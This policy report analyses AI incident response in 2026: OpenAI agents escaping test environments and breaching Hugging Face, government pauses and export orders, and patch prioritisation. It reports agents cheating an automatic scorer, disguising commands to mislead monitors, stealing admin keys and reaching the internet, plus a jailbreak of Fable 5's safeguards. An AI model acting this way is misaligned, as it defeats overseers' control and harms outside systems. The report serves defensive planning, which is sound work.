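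| That alert, to the start of the shutdown | 19 July 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| That alert, to the shutdown of the last known version of the research model | 19 July to 29 July | 10 days |

### How well the two companies contained it

Hugging Face responded well once it noticed the intrusion. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, although it couldn't recover what the agents had taken. But the attack may have ended because it was running out of agents, rather than because of this response. A large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents' actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

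OpenAI failed to contain the breach. It had more than three days between the second escape and the first command on a Hugging Face machine, but didn't start its shutdown until six days after the attack ended. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) is right to look beyond the technical flaws, because in June the alarm worked and the people who responded decided to continue. In their defence, a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert was easy to dismiss. The server crash, the main attack and both alerts all fell on weekends, when fewer senior people are likely to be at work.

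The delay on 19 July also caused harm. Between the alert and the start of the shutdown, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI now wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. If both limits had been met on 19 July, the tests would have stopped at about 13:00, before agents started reading the secrets at 14:43.

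OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it, so the rule about pausing when in doubt is probably the more important change.

Most of what the public knows about the response comes from OpenAI, because the independent investigation did not cover it. The agents' own transcripts may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had at some point disguised one command as another. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs available to its monitors, but investigators should still check transcripts against records from the machines the agents contacted.

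### Containment without neutralisation

The clean-up of 5 and 6 July included several of the right steps. OpenAI saved the evidence, revoked credentials, took the affected server offline and repaired the flaws it had found, but agents got out again within two days of the restart.

The repair left most of the cause in place. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI began training its persistent model on 11 June, when the message board was already a month old. The model learned in an environment where agents could help each other and reach the internet through the server. Deleting the messages did not change what the model had learned, because its weights had already changed. On the rebuilt server, it found another way to leave messages and another flaw it could use to reach the internet.

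The test also kept giving agents a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Replacing them would have removed much of the pressure to cheat, whatever state the server was in.

A simple check before the restart would not have revealed the danger. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, as they should have, but agents succeeded 35 hours later by a different route. Confirming that the old route is closed is weak evidence that a model can't find another, so a team has to let capable attackers look for other routes before it restarts anything.

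Material that agents leave behind can also restart an incident, even if those agents are no longer running. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the server used to approve administrators. They left the key and the code for using it in a part of the server's storage that any agent could read. Six days later, agents running on a different model found both and made themselves administrators.

Neutralisation therefore has to cover the flaw, the model, the tasks and anything the agents left behind. This is difficult if investigators disagree about the cause. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Keeping the solutions out of reach would remove much of the motive if Hugging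 Face is right, but agents would still have a reason to break out if Wijk and colleagues are.

After July, OpenAI approved restarts one type of work at a time, with tighter network limits and monitoring, and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests. It also stopped all training and use of the research model and any models derived from it. OpenAI could do without an experimental model that had no customers. A developer whose main product had the same fault would be under much more pressure to repair the server and keep using the model in the hope that the repair was enough.

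### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, NIST and two other US agencies published ten practices that cover most of these mistakes. The table groups the practices by the five stages the agencies use.

| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What it might have changed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, use infrastructure once where possible, allow only listed network addresses, and build ways to stop agents fast | OpenAI had given many agents the same password to a shared server |
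| Detect | Define what each agent may do, plant decoys and test the monitors | A decoy on the server might have shown sooner how far the agents had got |
| Respond | Write shutdown policies, save the weights and environments that investigators need, isolate, revoke, rebuild and find the root cause | A strict shutdown policy would have ended the test on 27 June |
| Recover | Check every layer of containment before restarting, and record the risks that remain | OpenAI resumed its tests two days after taking the server offline |
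| Report | Meet legal duties, share details with the agencies, and tell the public as early as feasible | OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and the public a day later |

The most useful advice is about restarting. According to The Vanguard USA, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before agents run again. Senior leaders should allow a restart only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. The practices also include looking for the root cause and not stopping at the flaw the agent used. The events of 5 July showed the need for this.

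National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the agencies' advice to build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This expectation is realistic, given that Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The agencies also want operators to restrict any way for an agent to restart itself or regain access later, and to watch especially for copying of model weights and for models running unmonitored.

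They recommend testing these controls with AI systems as well as people, but only where an AI that exceeds its bounds could not harm critical systems. That condition may be hard to meet, because the best way to test whether a strong agent can escape is to use another strong agent, which may also escape.

The practices are voluntary, so a developer that ignores them breaks no law unless it already had a legal duty to do what they recommend. The document sets no penalty for leaders who approve a restart too early, and the word "satisfied" gives them wide discretion over when to restart. A government could use contracts to make the practices binding on its own suppliers without waiting for new legislation.

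The monitoring the agencies describe gives victims little help. The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar points out that it covers the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. Records of those accounts and tokens are often the only ones a victim has. His example is a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days.

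The practices are written for developers, so they also don't cover the government's part. Officials still need to decide when to take over from a developer, which computing provider to call, and what to do about a copy on a machine the developer doesn't control. A national plan could adopt the practices as the developer's section and add these decisions.

### Where containment cannot work

Containment is impossible once copies can't be recalled, as when model weights have been published or people have already read about a method of misuse. A copy on a server abroad may be equally impossible to recall if that country's government won't help.

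Part of the Hugging Face breach had passed this point within hours. The agents used two public repositories to store their tools and some of the files they had taken. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security company, reports that the company's automatic monitoring listed 544 items in the repositories and retrieved 510. The agents had uploaded the items in less than nine hours. The company was collecting material for defenders, but criminals could have run the same kind of search, and stopping every agent on 12 July would not have recalled any files already copied.

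Responders can still contain the parts within reach. OpenAI reported the flaws in the server software to its maker, JFrog, so that other users could get a patch. Cancelling a stolen password stops anyone who has a copy from using it. Removing the copies of a model that responders can reach leaves fewer from which it can spread, even if others remain. But officials shouldn't say the incident is contained while copies are still running, because the public might relax.

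### Last-resort measures

If a highly capable AI had spread across the world and was causing catastrophic harm, a government might consider measures that affect every computer at once. In a 2025 analysis for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined three: shutting down the internet worldwide, using an electromagnetic pulse, and releasing a defensive AI to hunt the rogue AI. Nobody has tried any of them against an AI.

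An internet shutdown would stop copies from moving to new networks and cut them off from each other. It would not delete them, so copies inside a data centre could go on working, and any that survived could start spreading again when the network came back. No one has a single switch for the whole internet, which consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Egypt's government cut off most of the country for five days in 2011 by ordering a handful of companies to disconnect, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at around $90 million. Today a worldwide shutdown would also interrupt payments, hospitals and food deliveries, and responders would lose their means of sharing patches and warnings.

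An electromagnetic pulse powerful enough to help contain an incident would come from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth. The pulse would create surges in power lines and electronics over a very wide area. In 1962 an American test above the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and several satellites later failed. The effect of a pulse on a modern data centre is uncertain, because some equipment has shielding and many sites have their own generators. A copy of the weights on an unplugged drive would probably survive. Long power cuts could kill large numbers of people, and another nuclear state might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. Covering the whole world would take many explosions. It is hard to think of a case in which this would be the best option.

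A defensive AI is more precise, at least in principle. It could search for copies as fast as they spread and remove them without switching off everything else. In August 2003, somebody tried something similar with a much simpler program, Welchia, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for more computers clogged networks and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. A defensive AI would also have to enter computers without their owners' consent. It would need to be at least as capable as its target to find it, and the government might then have two uncontrolled systems.

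The rule for acting on an alarm sets a high bar for these measures. Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide shutdown would cost $1 trillion and avert a tenth of the loss. Even if officials were certain that the threat was real, the shutdown would be worth its cost only if they expected a loss of more than $10 trillion without it. The loss from an AI that threatened humanity's survival would easily exceed that, but the shutdown might avert almost none of it, because a single surviving copy could be enough for the AI to spread again.

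Smaller versions of two of these measures are much more promising. A government can prepare to disconnect one data centre or one damaged network, and test how hospitals would cope without it. Companies can run defensive AI on their own systems, as Hugging Face did when it detected the July intrusion.

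## Delaying the hazard to buy time for research and defence

When responders can't recall a hazard, they may still be able to slow it down. If thousands of people have already downloaded a dangerous model, a government can try to slow its spread, for instance by getting cloud companies to refuse to run it. If a developer has built such a model but not yet released it, or is about to train one, the government can try to delay the release or the training.

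Officials need to judge these two kinds of delay differently. Slowing a spread is worthwhile even if a measure stops only half of the new copies, and officials can check its effect by counting copies and seeing whether they take longer to double. Postponing an arrival tends to be all or nothing, because a single theft or release by a rival can end the delay. Until then there is nothing to count, so officials have to watch how close the rivals are.

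### Ways to slow a hazard

| Instrument | What it slows | What it depends on | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted or staged access | Wider release of a model | A hosted model, and a way to check who the users are | Stolen accounts |
| Export order | Use of a model by foreigners | A developer within the government's reach | Similar models from other countries |
| Pause in training | Arrival of a more capable model | The developer's consent, or a law | Rivals keep training |
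| Pause in tool use | Harm from agents during training and tests | A full list of the jobs that give models tools | Jobs missing from the list |
| Limit on computing power | Training of new models, and the spread of large copies | Providers that check what customers run | Private machines and smaller models |
| Withheld publication | Spread of a method or of knowledge about a flaw | Very few people knowing it | Somebody else discovers it |

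Staged access usually does the least damage, because it gives people who defend computer systems a model before everyone else. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department cleared the model for public release on 9 July, after twelve days (Information Matters, *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, 2026).

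A pause in tool use is narrower than a pause in training. A model that can only write text can't break into a server by itself, so taking away its tools removes most of the danger that agents pose while other research continues.

Withholding publication works best with an end date. When Google's security researchers find a flaw, they normally give the software's maker 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. Scientific methods are harder to keep secret. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared with their methods by the end of June.

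### How much time a halt buys

A six-month halt rarely gives researchers six months. They need time to get started, and a rival may produce the same hazard before the halt ends. A planner can estimate what remains:

usable time = the shorter of the halt and the nearest rival's lag − set-up time

Suppose a developer stops for six months, its nearest rival is two months behind, and researchers need three weeks to hire people, agree on access and get their equipment running. The researchers then have about 40 days to work before the rival catches up. Extending the halt to a year would add no time, because the rival would still catch up after two months. Cutting the set-up time to one week would add 14 days, so a government can gain more by having contracts and staff ready than by ordering a longer halt.

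A rival can cut a delay short, as happened with GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced this language model but held back the full version, partly because people might use it to write fake news. It released the full model in November, nearly nine months later. Two researchers from Brown University had published their own version in August, so the delay provided about six months, before subtracting any set-up time.

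The relevant rival is whoever would release the same hazard. If the fear is that criminals will use a model without safeguards, developers of open-weight models count as rivals, but a competitor that keeps its model behind strong safeguards does not. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months overall. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. With a six-month halt and three weeks of set-up, a four-month lag gives about 14 weeks of usable time. A seven-month lag gives about 23 weeks, because the halt ends before open-weight models catch up.

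These estimates compare models' test scores and may miss a much better model that a developer hasn't released. Planners also can't tell from an average gap when an open-weight model will acquire a particular dangerous skill, or how long criminals will take to use it. If somebody steals the weights, the lag immediately falls to zero.

The halt itself may also lengthen the lag. Trailing developers learn from the leaders' products, sometimes by training their own models on the leaders' output, and a halt would give them less to learn from. Some supporters of a slowdown guess that Chinese developers, now about six months behind, would need 10 to 14 months to catch up if American developers halted. Nobody has tested this, so six months is the safer figure for planning.

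The rival's lag matters only for hazards that the rival could also produce. If a company stops training because its own agents keep escaping, it can use the whole pause to fix the problem, whatever its competitors do.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to around 50 organisations that search for software flaws so that owners can fix them before attackers find them. In a letter on 12 June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the letter as an export control directive. The US government had never before used one against an AI company, according to Computer Weekly's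 *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later gave a fuller account of the grounds in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, many found the same flaws and all could write the same code.

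If that is right, the order did not delay the hazard or buy any usable time, because other models with the same ability were already on sale and the nearest rival's lag was zero. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the claim is specific, and the government could have checked it by giving the same prompts to other companies' models.

Officials couldn't know on the first evening whether the prompt was a minor trick or the first sign of a way to unlock all of the model's hacking skills. Stopping access for a day or two while they found out would have been reasonable, even if the alarm was probably false. But the order stayed in force for 18 days, although Anthropic said on the day it received the order that other public models could find the same flaws.

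Anthropic used the time to train a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that government testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

The company also began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which may prove more useful than the repair. The scale would score each way of bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The technique in Amazon's report would have scored very low on the first of these. With such a scale, officials could have agreed before June which scores justified a halt.

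The order ended through negotiation. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after testing the new safeguards. Anthropic also promised earlier access for government testers, faster warnings and computing power for joint research. The original letter gave so little detail that the company had no clear conditions to meet, and other developers can't tell from this case what would end a future order.

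The order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. They lost access for at least two weeks, although a delay is supposed to give defenders time for this work. It would have made more sense to restrict only the public version and let these organisations keep their access.

### The effect abroad

Britain asked for an exemption and didn't get one. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable before release, according to New Statesman (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost a tool they had built into their work. That probably overstates the damage in most cases, because few organisations can have depended on a model that was three days old. EU officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with the US, but Chandler (2026) reported on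 22 June, in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, that the US had made no commitments.

The UK government then ordered an urgent review of what losing access to new American models would cost the economy and whether it would weaken the country's cyber defences. Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays a Financial Times report, says officials expected to finish within weeks. Information Matters reports that a House of Commons committee had already warned that the country's access to AI could be "cut off at the whim of its partners".

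Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, found some comfort in the episode. As Fakti explains, Anthropic couldn't cut off foreigners alone, so Americans lost the model too, and the order also hurt the government that issued it. That deterrent will disappear once developers can check nationality reliably. The same precise controls that would let a government keep hospitals connected during an emergency would also make it easier to cut off an ally.

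A country that relies on foreign models can prepare for losing access to them. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends recording this loss as a national risk and negotiating guarantees between governments, because a commercial contract can't override an export order.

### What the company pauses achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work in 2026. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the pauses up to the end of August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers the September pause.

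| What stopped | How long | What the company found or fixed | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments, from April | About a month | Faults in over 10% of the environments | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| OpenAI: training of new models meant for release, in the summer | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Each type of work had to meet new security rules |
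| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 18 August | No results by then, but smaller runs were testing model behaviour and the safeguards | OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended |
| Anthropic: hacking tests by outside partners, in the summer | Over by 31 August | Checks that a test environment is sealed, and live monitoring | Partners had to adopt the new practices |
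| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, in the summer | Several weeks, and longer for some | A monitor that spots attempts to escape | Some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, from September | 11 days | Unknown software flaws and faulty settings | OpenAI had to repair them and improve its monitoring and shutdown systems |

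The summer pause was OpenAI's first for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI used part of the pause to investigate this. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it concluded that with the right tools Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The new monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about a fifth of that used by the work being monitored.

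These repairs didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

This time OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own systems before it restarted. The agents broke out of their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This was the company's own assessment, and it wanted to restart. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's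 actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also published figures showing how a partial pause can shift computing power to other models. On 7 August, it restricted Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the next week the computing power assigned to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%, but the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power covered by these figures, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

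This evidence covers only one week at one company, but it suggests that halting a single model slows that model far more than it slows the company. If the danger is specific to Astra, this is a good result, because other research continues with little disruption. If the aim is to slow progress in general, a government would have to limit total computing power or specify what developers may do with the share freed by the halt.

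Anthropic's April freeze has the clearest rule for ending a pause. Its staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them, so the company stopped all changes, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a review. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before going back. The rule still depended on the reviewers' judgement, and Anthropic found cases in which they had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in training.

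In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the model keeps it from the public, but doesn't prevent another incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began inside OpenAI, unless the company also restricts its own use of the model.

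### What research the time should buy

Before a halt begins, someone has to decide who will do what and by when. The table shows such a plan for the 40 usable days in the earlier example, with illustrative dates.

| Work | Question | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for restart | What must the model and its environment pass? | The government's AI institute, or an outside evaluator | Written by day 5, run from day 30 |
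| Detection | Would the monitors catch this behaviour now, and has it happened before? | The developer's security team | Day 10 |
| Cause | Why did the model do it? | The developer's researchers, with an outside reviewer | First answer by day 20 |
| Patches | Which flaws did it use, and who can repair them? | The software's makers, with the national cybersecurity agency tracking progress | Day 25 |

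The tests come first because people are tempted to lower a standard once they know what the results will be. The tests also need to resemble the incident. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a deliberately broken hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. A model that passes may still misbehave in other situations, and Anthropic says finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

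Detection is the quickest job because investigators can start with records they already have. During its summer pause, Anthropic ran new monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. The checks found several faulty settings that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

Establishing the cause will usually take longest. Anthropic suspected that its models had learned to misbehave from training tasks that rewarded cheating, so it trained a large model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not go nearly as far. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't prove that cheating caused the actual incidents, and Anthropic thinks there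 were other causes. Its investigation was still unfinished when it published the result at the end of August, a month after reporting the incidents. A planner should therefore expect only a provisional answer by day 20.

Someone needs to be responsible for each patch, because a fix can exist without reaching anybody. The agents that attacked OpenAI's systems in September found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by a lot of web software. Brotli's programmers had fixed the flaw in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so most users gained nothing from the months that followed. The programmers have now released the fix, but getting people to install it is a separate task.

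Forty days would not be enough to do the jobs one after another. Teams can work on detection, the cause and the patches at the same time, but the final tests have to wait until the patches are finished. If the patches were 10 days late, the dates in the table would leave only five days for testing. Officials should then let the developer restart less, because a rushed test is likely to miss the next escape route.

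### The case for a negotiated slowdown

The main argument for pausing jointly is that a company pausing alone can gain no more time than its lead over its nearest rival. In the earlier example, a six-month halt gave only 40 usable days because a rival was two months behind. If that rival joined and the nearest developer outside the halt was six months behind, the same halt would give about 162 usable days.

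In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, likewise told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordination between laboratories and between countries, according to Fortune. Such support commits companies to little while no mechanism exists, and a general slowdown could also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

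Some supporters of a delay want to negotiate it in stages, because a treaty could take years and a crisis may allow only weeks. American companies would first sign a common pledge. The United States and China would then agree to a rough interim deal lasting about three months and covering only the few data centres large enough to train the most dangerous models. Inspectors, satellites and spies would check compliance, since governments already trust these methods. The interim deal would buy time to develop better verification and negotiate a lasting agreement.

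Either side could cheat by hiding a data centre, splitting a training run across several sites, or continuing to improve its methods with smaller experiments. Supporters reply that an interim deal can be useful even if some cheating goes undetected. If hiding the work makes it slower, the deal still delays the hazard, and a short deal limits what either side can gain by cheating successfully.

A harder problem is that developers keep accumulating chips during a halt. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every year. After a six-month halt it would have 41% more, which it could use to make up some of the lost time quickly. So the deal also needs a rule for the restart, such as a limit on the size of training runs that rises in steps as developers pass each set of tests.

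### The case against delay

Critics argue that delay also harms people, because those who might have benefited from a better medical tool or a faster security check have to wait. These people are harder to identify than the victims of an incident. Even a halt meant to improve security can cause this kind of harm, as happened when defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Staged access answers much of the objection by letting the most valuable users continue, but somebody has to choose those users, and small and foreign organisations will probably come last.

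Critics also argue that a halt lets rivals catch up. The strength of this argument depends on the length of the halt and the size of the lead. Two weeks is about a ninth of a four-month lead over open-weight models, but it may be the whole of a lead over a close competitor. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer and still began releasing Astra on 3 September, so a leading company can evidently manage a short pause. That is little evidence about a six-month halt, against which critics have a much stronger case unless the main rivals stop too.

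Critics also fear that a temporary halt will never end, and past halts have overrun. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in the H5N1 experiments that had caused the dispute over publication, and it lasted a year. Officials have a reason to extend a halt, because they take more blame if they lift it and something goes wrong than if they keep it a little longer.

The usual remedy is an expiry date, but the condition for ending the halt matters as much. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model impossible to trick. If the government had insisted on that in June, Fable 5 might still be unavailable. A developer could meet a narrower condition, for example that the reported technique fails in 99% of attempts and that outside testers given two weeks can't find another that works as well. If the model fails, the government can renew the halt, but it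 should have to publish which test the model failed.

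## Mitigating harm and recovering once the hazard has spread

When a halt ends, or when a hazard has spread too widely for anyone to slow it, officials have to protect the people and services it could hurt. Much of this work falls to hospitals, water companies, banks and local councils, which mostly have no AI specialists and may never find out which model caused the problem.

Responders also need a different measure of success, because a hospital cares less about how many copies exist than about whether it can treat patients. For attacks on computer systems, a planner can roughly estimate

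damage = attacks × share that succeed × loss per day × days to restore service

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of 1,000 attacks succeed and each success costs $1 million a day for 10 days. The total damage is $1 billion. Patching lowers the share of attacks that succeed, switching to manual operation lowers the daily loss, and good backups shorten the outage. If each measure halves the factor it affects, the damage falls to $125 million for the same number of attacks. Patching alone would have to stop seven in eight of the otherwise successful attacks to achieve the same reduction.

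### Which flaws to patch first

AI helps attackers find flaws and exploit them, so owners have less time to install a patch. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), responded on 10 June with a directive that makes federal civilian agencies rank flaws by four questions:

- Can people reach the machine from the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- Would it give them total control of the machine, or only partial control?

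Agencies have three days to fix the worst flaws, whereas earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. CyberScoop reports that the three-day deadline applies to flaws that meet all four tests, but Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) says meeting three is enough. For the most severe cases, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch generally doesn't remove an intruder, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) explains.

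In return, agencies can leave minor flaws for later. When CISA examined one agency, 1% of its flaws needed fixing within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. An agency with 10,000 open flaws and the same mix would have 100 urgent ones. The small share of urgent flaws makes the three-day deadline more plausible, but Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet it. The legal article *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (Mondaq, 2026) calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting them, so it is too early to judge compliance.

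CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. AI probably didn't cause this decline, since Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

CISA also does not ask what the machine does. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) says the directive focuses on machines at the edge of a network. For those inside, CISA recommends other defences, such as dividing the network into sections and using stronger log-in checks. A national planner should also ask what the consequences of an attack would be, as in this invented example.

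| System | Chance of a successful attack this week | Loss if it succeeds | Time to patch | Expected loss averted per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information website | 30% | $100,000 | 2 hours | $15,000 |
| Hospital records server, reachable from the internet | 10% | $20 million | 20 hours | $100,000 |
| Water pump controller, on an internal network | 1% | $200 million | 40 hours | $50,000 |

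An hour spent on the pump controller averts more than three times as much loss as an hour spent on the website, even though the website could meet all four of CISA's tests and the controller fails the first. If engineers can disconnect the controller in an hour and run the pumps by hand, they should do that before they patch anything, because it averts the expected $2 million loss straight away.

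### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A large share of the world's websites run on PHP, a programming language. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, working with an AI model, found two flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a server. The PHP Foundation released patches on 21 October, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, tracked how quickly people installed them.

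Owners patched about 4.3 million services on each of the next two days, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By the morning of 26 October, the rate had fallen to about 346,000 a day, with 32.4 million services still vulnerable. Four days later, 29.6 million remained, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Laziness explains only part of this. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that about 24 million services ran versions so old that PHP's programmers offered no finished update, only source code that owners had to build in themselves. Owners could simply install a new release on just 8.8 million of the vulnerable services, or 27%. After the first week, more government reminders would have done little for the other owners, who needed help moving to a newer version or isolating the server. These counts are probably too high, because some suppliers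 repair PHP without changing the version number that Censys reads, but they also leave out the more than half of all PHP services that hide their version.

Little damage followed, as far as anyone knows. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) found only a handful of confirmed break-ins after three weeks and millions of attempts, and some experts thought the threat was overblown. But Entrevue reports that hackers linked to China took full control of 25 servers in four countries. Mass attacks were difficult because an attacker had to know the exact version and build of PHP on each server. Finding that out is tedious but not hard, and AI agents are good at tedious work, so planners shouldn't count on the next flaw doing so little damage.

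*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years. PHP's foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Funding a few more programmers on projects like this may be a government's cheapest mitigation.

### Disconnecting and working by hand

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't patch PHP to take their systems offline. The Metropolitan Police took its website down, as did many public bodies in Europe. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026) lists the French government's local offices, a German federal IT provider and many Dutch hospitals among them. The French and German closures were precautions. Australia's signals agency took down the site that carried its guidance. Agencies should therefore keep a copy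 of their emergency advice with a different host.

A public website can usually close for a day without much harm, but a hospital or power company can disconnect only if its staff can work without the connection. In December 2015, hackers opened switches at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours.

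Working manually also requires supplies. In June 2024, criminals disabled a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and staff could no longer match blood quickly. They relied on type O, which is safe for most patients, until it ran short and the health service had to appeal for donors. An exercise that tested only whether staff knew the paper procedure would not have revealed the risk of a shortage.

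In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) warns that companies may redesign essential services so that they can't run without AI. He wants operators to keep manual or older systems as a fallback, though he accepts that these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He also wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's AI without switching off everyone else's. At present, a misbehaving AI is hard to distinguish from other customers' activity.

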